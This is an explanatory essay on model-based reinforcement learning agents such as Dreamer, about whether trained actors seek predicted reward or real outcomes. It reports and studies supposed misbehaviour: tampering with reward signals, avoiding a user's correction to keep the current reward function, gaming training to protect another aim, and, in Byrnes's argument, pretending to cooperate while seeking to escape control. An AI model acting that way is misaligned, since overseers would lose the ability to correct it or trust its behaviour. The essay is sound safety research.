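Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings. People could then steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl. This tested the model's predictions but not a policy trained on them. Training favors actions that raise a policy's reward, so the policy could find errors that human operators never come across. The cube-grasping policy in *World-VLA-Loop* found such an error, and the researchers corrected it with new data rather than a prior.

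### Changing the objective or the model

Uncertainty penalties and behavior priors change the actor's objective. MOReL also redirects some imagined transitions to a HALT state, but leaves the networks that predict ordinary transitions unchanged. Short rollouts change the objective less visibly, by replacing predicted rewards with the critic's estimates. If researchers removed one of these limits and continued training, the actor could exploit the same errors again. New data changes the model itself, so any correction also helps later actors, including those trained on a different reward.

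Pessimism and new data collection can work against each other. A penalized actor avoids the states where its model is uncertain, so if it also collects the data, the model doesn't improve there. Chen and colleagues point out that noise or a disturbance can still push the real agent into such a state, where neither the model nor the policy has had much training.

This is why their agent, RECON, trains a separate explorer to find uncertain states from which the main policy could recover. The explorer acts for 15 periods of 10 steps in each 500-step episode, and the main policy acts the rest of the time. All the data go to one shared world model, and only the main policy runs after training. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains in simulated walking, navigation and object handling. But for 30% of each training episode, the agent seeks out situations its model can't predict well, while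 relying on the same model to judge whether it can recover. A wrong judgment does little harm in a simulator, but in dense traffic it could cause the crash that the penalty was meant to prevent.

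## Does the actor seek predicted reward or real outcomes?

Penalties and priors limit what an actor gains from a model's errors, but they don't settle what a trained actor would pursue in a situation it never practiced. Suppose a Dreamer agent learns to find cheese in mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which in every training maze lies in the top right corner. After training, its actor goes straight there. One could make three claims about it:

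- **Selection:** training favored this actor's parameters because they led to high predicted reward.
- **Behavior:** in new situations, the actor acts as if it were pursuing predicted reward.
- **Representation:** the actor's network computes something like predicted reward and chooses actions because they raise it.

The selection claim is true of every Dreamer agent by construction, but it doesn't establish the other two claims. In training, an actor would have taken the same actions whether its goal was the cheese, the corner or wherever the model predicts reward, so it would have earned the same return.

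Moving the cheese would not fully show whether the actor seeks predicted reward or real outcomes, because the world model learned from the same mazes and may predict reward in the corner too. An actor that walks to an empty corner may have learned the wrong goal, or it may be seeking reward that the model wrongly predicts there. Behavior that matches predicted reward also wouldn't show that the network computes reward, because a large enough set of habits, such as turning toward any visible cheese, could produce the same match in many new mazes.

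### Changing the reward head

In DreamerV3, the actor, the critic and a small network called the reward head each read the world model's latent state. To act, the program updates this state with the latest image and samples an action from the actor, which Hafner and colleagues describe as acting "without lookahead". The program doesn't use the reward head's output to choose the action.

If we freeze every network and reverse the sign of the reward head's output, so that it predicts −1 for reaching the cheese, the actor still chooses exactly the same actions given the same images and random numbers. It walks to the cheese even though the model now predicts a penalty there. We can infer this from how the parts connect, without an experiment. A planner such as PlaNet, which adds up the head's predictions for each candidate plan, would start avoiding the cheese at its next decision.

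A planner that also uses a critic would respond only partly if the reward head's predictions were reversed in sign. TD-MPC2 scores a plan by adding three predicted rewards to a critic's estimate of the return after them. If every reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, the plan's score is 100, with 2.97 from the reward head and 97.03 from the critic. Reversing the reward head's predictions lowers the score only to 94.06, because the critic still reflects the old rewards.

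Dreamer's actor changes only when training resumes. At that point, an imagined rollout that reaches the cheese returns −1 where the critic predicted about 1, so REINFORCE makes the last step less likely. The actor takes longer to change fully because the critic has to relearn its estimates, and DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded rewards, which are still higher for reaching the cheese. If the world model were also trained, the recorded rewards would gradually restore its reward head.

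The thought experiment shows only that the actor doesn't use the reward head while acting. The world model learns partly by predicting rewards, so the latent state, which the actor takes as input, contains information about reward. The actor's own layers could compute a second estimate of reward from it, and changing the head would not affect that estimate.

The argument is also weaker for more capable actors. An actor might learn to plan by predicting the results of several actions within its own layers and choosing the best. Dreamer's actor makes only one pass through its network per action, which allows little planning of this kind, but a policy that can reason at length before acting could do much more. Even then, the actor might plan to reach the cheese or the corner instead of to get reward.

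An actor that could model its own training might collect rewards to protect another aim. Suppose it wants to reach the corner and understands that low rewards would lead to updates that change this aim. It might then collect rewards during training and stop when training ends. If it learned that someone had changed the reward head, its behavior could change at once, even though the head does not feed into the actor.

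### Wrong predictions, tampered signals and learned correlates

A cleaning robot that earns a reward of 1 when a program detects trash in a bin on camera could fail in three ways that look alike from outside. It might wave its arm over the bin because the world model wrongly predicts a reward for doing so. It might tape a picture of a full bin over the camera, which does trigger the reward. Or, if the bin was always blue in training, it might drop trash into a blue laundry basket.

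| Failure | Predicted reward | Reward received | Trash in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a model error (waving) | 1 | 0 | no |
| Tampering with the reward signal (picture) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Pursuing a correlate of reward (basket) | 0, if the model is accurate | 0 | no |

Comparing imagined and realized returns exposes the waving but not the taped-up picture, because the model is wrong about the reward for waving and right about the reward for the picture. New data correct the mistake and confirm the accurate prediction, so a more accurate world model can make tampering easier to learn. By the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a perfect transition model is not exploitable because it ranks every policy as the environment does, but it would still predict the reward for taping up the picture.

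*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two types of tampering: an agent can change the program that computes the reward, or change the information that program receives. The paper excludes cases where the program rewards something the designer didn't intend, because the agent then exploits a bad reward function without interfering with it.

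### Delusion boxes

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would tamper with their inputs if they could. They put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the environment and a program for the box, which can alter the next observation in any way.

Their agents are idealized planners based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future utility. If utility is the observed reward, the agent can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever.

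Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most

p · r̄ + (1 − p)

because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9. Doing well at the real task raises the threshold but doesn't remove the incentive.

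Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One seeks a goal defined by its observations, so it uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success. The other tries to predict its inputs, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the environment the agent is trying to learn about.

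In a simplified case where the environment can also modify the agent's code, the reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The box guarantees its reward, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code.

These agents pursue observed reward by definition, since they search for it before every action. The argument assumes the representation claim without establishing it. A frozen Dreamer actor does no such search, so adding a new delusion box would not by itself lead the actor to use it. But if the world model learned what the box does, imagined rollouts that used it would have the highest returns, and further training would train the actor to use it.

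### Rewarding the state of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent first infers a model from its history of observations and actions. It then computes, in simplified notation,

utility = sum over possible states z of P(z | history) · u(z)

Suppose u is 1 if there is trash in the bin and 0 otherwise, and the model gives a 10% probability that there is. The utility is then 0.1. Taping a picture over the camera leaves it at 0.1, because the taping is part of the history the model uses to estimate that probability. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their well-being rather than what he sees.

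Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. The proposal also requires the designer to describe trash and bins in a way that the program can match to structures in a learned model, and the match may fail. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard adds that the model must be accurate, but argues that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures than wireheading (seeking reward signals directly). For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. The accuracy condition is hard to meet for an actor trained in imagination, because training exploits the model's errors.

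DreamerV3 resembles Hibbard's design in that its reward head also takes as input a latent state summarizing past images and actions. But the head learns to predict whatever reward signal arrives. If the taped picture earns a real reward of 1, the head learns to predict 1 for a state in which a picture covers the camera, whereas Hibbard's utility function would still depend on the trash.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same distinction formally. An agent whose utility depends only on the underlying state has no incentive to delude itself, but an agent whose utility equals the reward it receives does, because fixing that reward at 1 gives it the highest possible utility.

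Everitt and colleagues analyze a related remedy for changes to the reward program. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything.

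The remedy is to score every simulated future with the agent's current reward function, so that changing the function later earns nothing extra. How well this works depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions. If it expects a changed reward function to change them, it avoids the user to protect its current function, and collects rocks. If it plans as though the current function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds, as the designer intended.

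Dreamer also scores imagined futures with its current reward head, but this protects against tampering only until the head trains on data collected after tampering. Once the dataset includes steps where both rocks and diamonds give reward, the head learns to predict those rewards, and training in imagination pushes the actor toward the tiles. Scoring imagined outcomes with a fixed function of the rocks and diamonds would avoid this, if the designer could write that function correctly.

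Everitt and colleagues analyze only outer alignment, meaning whether an agent that optimizes the training objective has a reason to tamper. They leave aside whether a trained network adopts that objective at all, which is the question of inner alignment.

### Would training produce a reward-seeker?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns behavior, so the agent need not represent reward explicitly. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will generally not produce agents that value reward above all else.

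In Turner's account, reward matters because of the updates it causes. When a robot puts trash in a bin and someone presses a reward button, the update strengthens the computations that recognized and grasped the trash. It doesn't create thoughts about reward unless such thoughts were already influencing the robot's actions. A robot that later understands the button may still leave it alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning up. (A footnote quotes a remark by Quintin Pope that the robot might want control of the button anyway, to prevent unwanted changes to its values.)

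Turner also rejects the inference that agents selected for getting reward are therefore motivated by it. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people don't mainly try to maximize it. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the cheese. Turner does expect intelligent agents to have some weaker values about reward.

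A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to model-free policy gradients such as PPO and REINFORCE. The essay suggests that its main lessons also apply to model-based agents, although the details affect which values develop. DreamerV3's actor learns by REINFORCE, so much of the argument applies to it, but it practices mostly in imagination. This matters for Turner's proposal to keep the button out of the robot's reach until it can model the effects of pressing it, so that it doesn't press the button by accident early in training.

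Imagination makes that precaution less reliable. An action that the actor samples once in a billion steps would occur about 468 times in DreamerV2's 468 billion imagined states, but probably never in the real game. The actor could therefore learn to press a button it had never pressed in the real environment, if the world model could predict the resulting reward. The model would need either recorded presses or successful generalization from something similar to make that prediction.

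One objection to Turner's view comes from agents that search, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. AlphaZero trains its network on the results of a tree search, and further search keeps correcting the network's mistakes. One can therefore regard the network as a cache of search results, and the whole system as optimizing reward even while the cache is imperfect. This fairly describes Dreamer's training loop, which keeps moving the actor toward higher predicted reward, but not a frozen actor, because nothing corrects a frozen actor when it arrives at an empty corner.

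In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers agents that plan as they act, using a learned world model, reward model and value function. He argues that such an agent generally pursues learned desires for things in its world model, such as candy or friendship, rather than a high reward signal. A separate learning process adjusts these desires when the reward differs from what the agent predicted.

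Two features of this process make a desire for reward itself less likely to form. First, credit may go mainly to whatever came just before the reward. Second, once a desire for candy predicts the reward correctly, no prediction error remains to create a new desire. A person who later learns that candy triggers certain brain signals doesn't automatically start wanting those signals. Similarly, once DreamerV3's critic predicts returns correctly, the actor's advantages average zero, and training has no general tendency to replace one successful strategy with another that gets the same return.

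Byrnes thinks a robot might or might not want to seize its reward button, and that any desire for reward would more likely be one of several motives than the only one. His account fits MuZero or TD-MPC2 better than Dreamer, which doesn't use its reward head or critic while acting.

Byrnes is more pessimistic in his later essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), which concerns rewards that depend only on visible behavior or the state of the world. With such rewards, a penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes concludes that sufficiently capable agents would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control.

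This argument doesn't require the agent to want reward. An agent that wanted to write a good scientific paper could also benefit from stolen money and computing power. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes's longer treatment of the topic, a pessimistic speaker does expect such an agent to grab the reward button. These agents would use a form of actor-critic, model-based learning that nobody has invented yet, and could make unusual plans that succeed on the first attempt. Dreamer belongs to the same broad family, but its actor improves through repeated imagined practice, so the argument has little bearing on current Dreamer agents.

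Training on many different tasks may make reward-seeking more likely. With 100 equally common tasks, a habit that helps in only one gets strengthened in 1% of episodes, whereas reasoning about how to get reward could help in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even when it is very rare at first. Turner raises the same possibility, but notes that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

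The toy model assumes that some reward-seeking reasoning exists from the start. This is more plausible for a language model trained on text about rewards than for a Dreamer actor that starts from random parameters. The argument also requires task variety, and Dreamer 4, which learns 20 tasks with one policy, has more of it than an agent trained on a single game.

Which reward an actor is supposed to seek also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that pursue reward over the current episode from those that pursue the return credited to their current action. In Dreamer, that return includes the critic's estimates. An actor that pursued credited return would go to the overvalued end of the earlier corridor, while one that pursued predicted reward would have no reason to, because every reward there was 0.

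### Evidence on what actors learn to pursue

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers have discussed wireheading extensively in theory but rarely demonstrated it empirically. The closest experiments study agents that exploit loopholes in reward functions. There is even less evidence about what Dreamer's actors learn to pursue, and no published experiment appears to separate predicted reward from its correlates in such an actor.

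Cases of actors exploiting their learned models support the selection claim but not the representation claim. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom controller exploited its model even though it was a single linear layer that could not simulate and compare futures.

Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is more relevant. The cheese example comes from experiments with PPO agents, which have no world model. The agents trained in mazes with the cheese near the top right corner, and often went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. More practice in imagination would not resolve whether the goal was the cheese or the corner for Dreamer if its model generated only mazes like those in the recordings.

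Dreamer allows a better test because it trains the world model and the actor in separate stages, so the world model can learn facts about reward that the actor never practices with.

1. Record random play in small mazes containing cheese, a key and a sign that shows which of the two objects gives a reward. Vary the sign and the positions, and train the world model on all the recordings.
2. Train the actor and critic in imagination, starting only from mazes where the sign shows cheese and the cheese is in the top right corner.
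3. Freeze all the networks. Place the agent in new mazes where the cheese, the key and the corner are far apart, and change the sign in half of them.
4. Check that the reward head predicts the reward correctly in both cases, and that a planner using the same model reaches the rewarded object.

The actor's destination would then depend on what it had learned to pursue:

| What the actor pursues | Sign shows cheese | Sign shows key |
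|---|---|---|
| The top right corner | corner | corner |
| Cheese | cheese | cheese |
| Predicted reward | cheese | key |

The test would need many training runs, since actors that start from different random parameters may learn different goals. It would also need mazes with an unfamiliar sign that has no meaning, to check that the actor isn't just reacting to novelty.

Going to the key would support the behavior claim. To test the representation claim, researchers would have to find activity in the actor that tracks which object the model predicts will give a reward. Finding it wouldn't be enough, because the latent state carries this information whether or not the actor uses it. They would also have to change that activity, without changing the images or the rest of the network, and see whether the actor switches to the other object.

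A final stage could test whether the actor would tamper with its reward signal. The recordings would include a switch that turns on the signal without the agent reaching either object, but the actor's imagined rollouts would start too far away to reach the switch. Researchers would then freeze the actor and let it choose between the switch and cheese that the sign marks as worthless. An actor that reliably chose the switch would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer on this task. If actors chose the switch only after further training on rollouts that reach it, the result would support only the selection claim.
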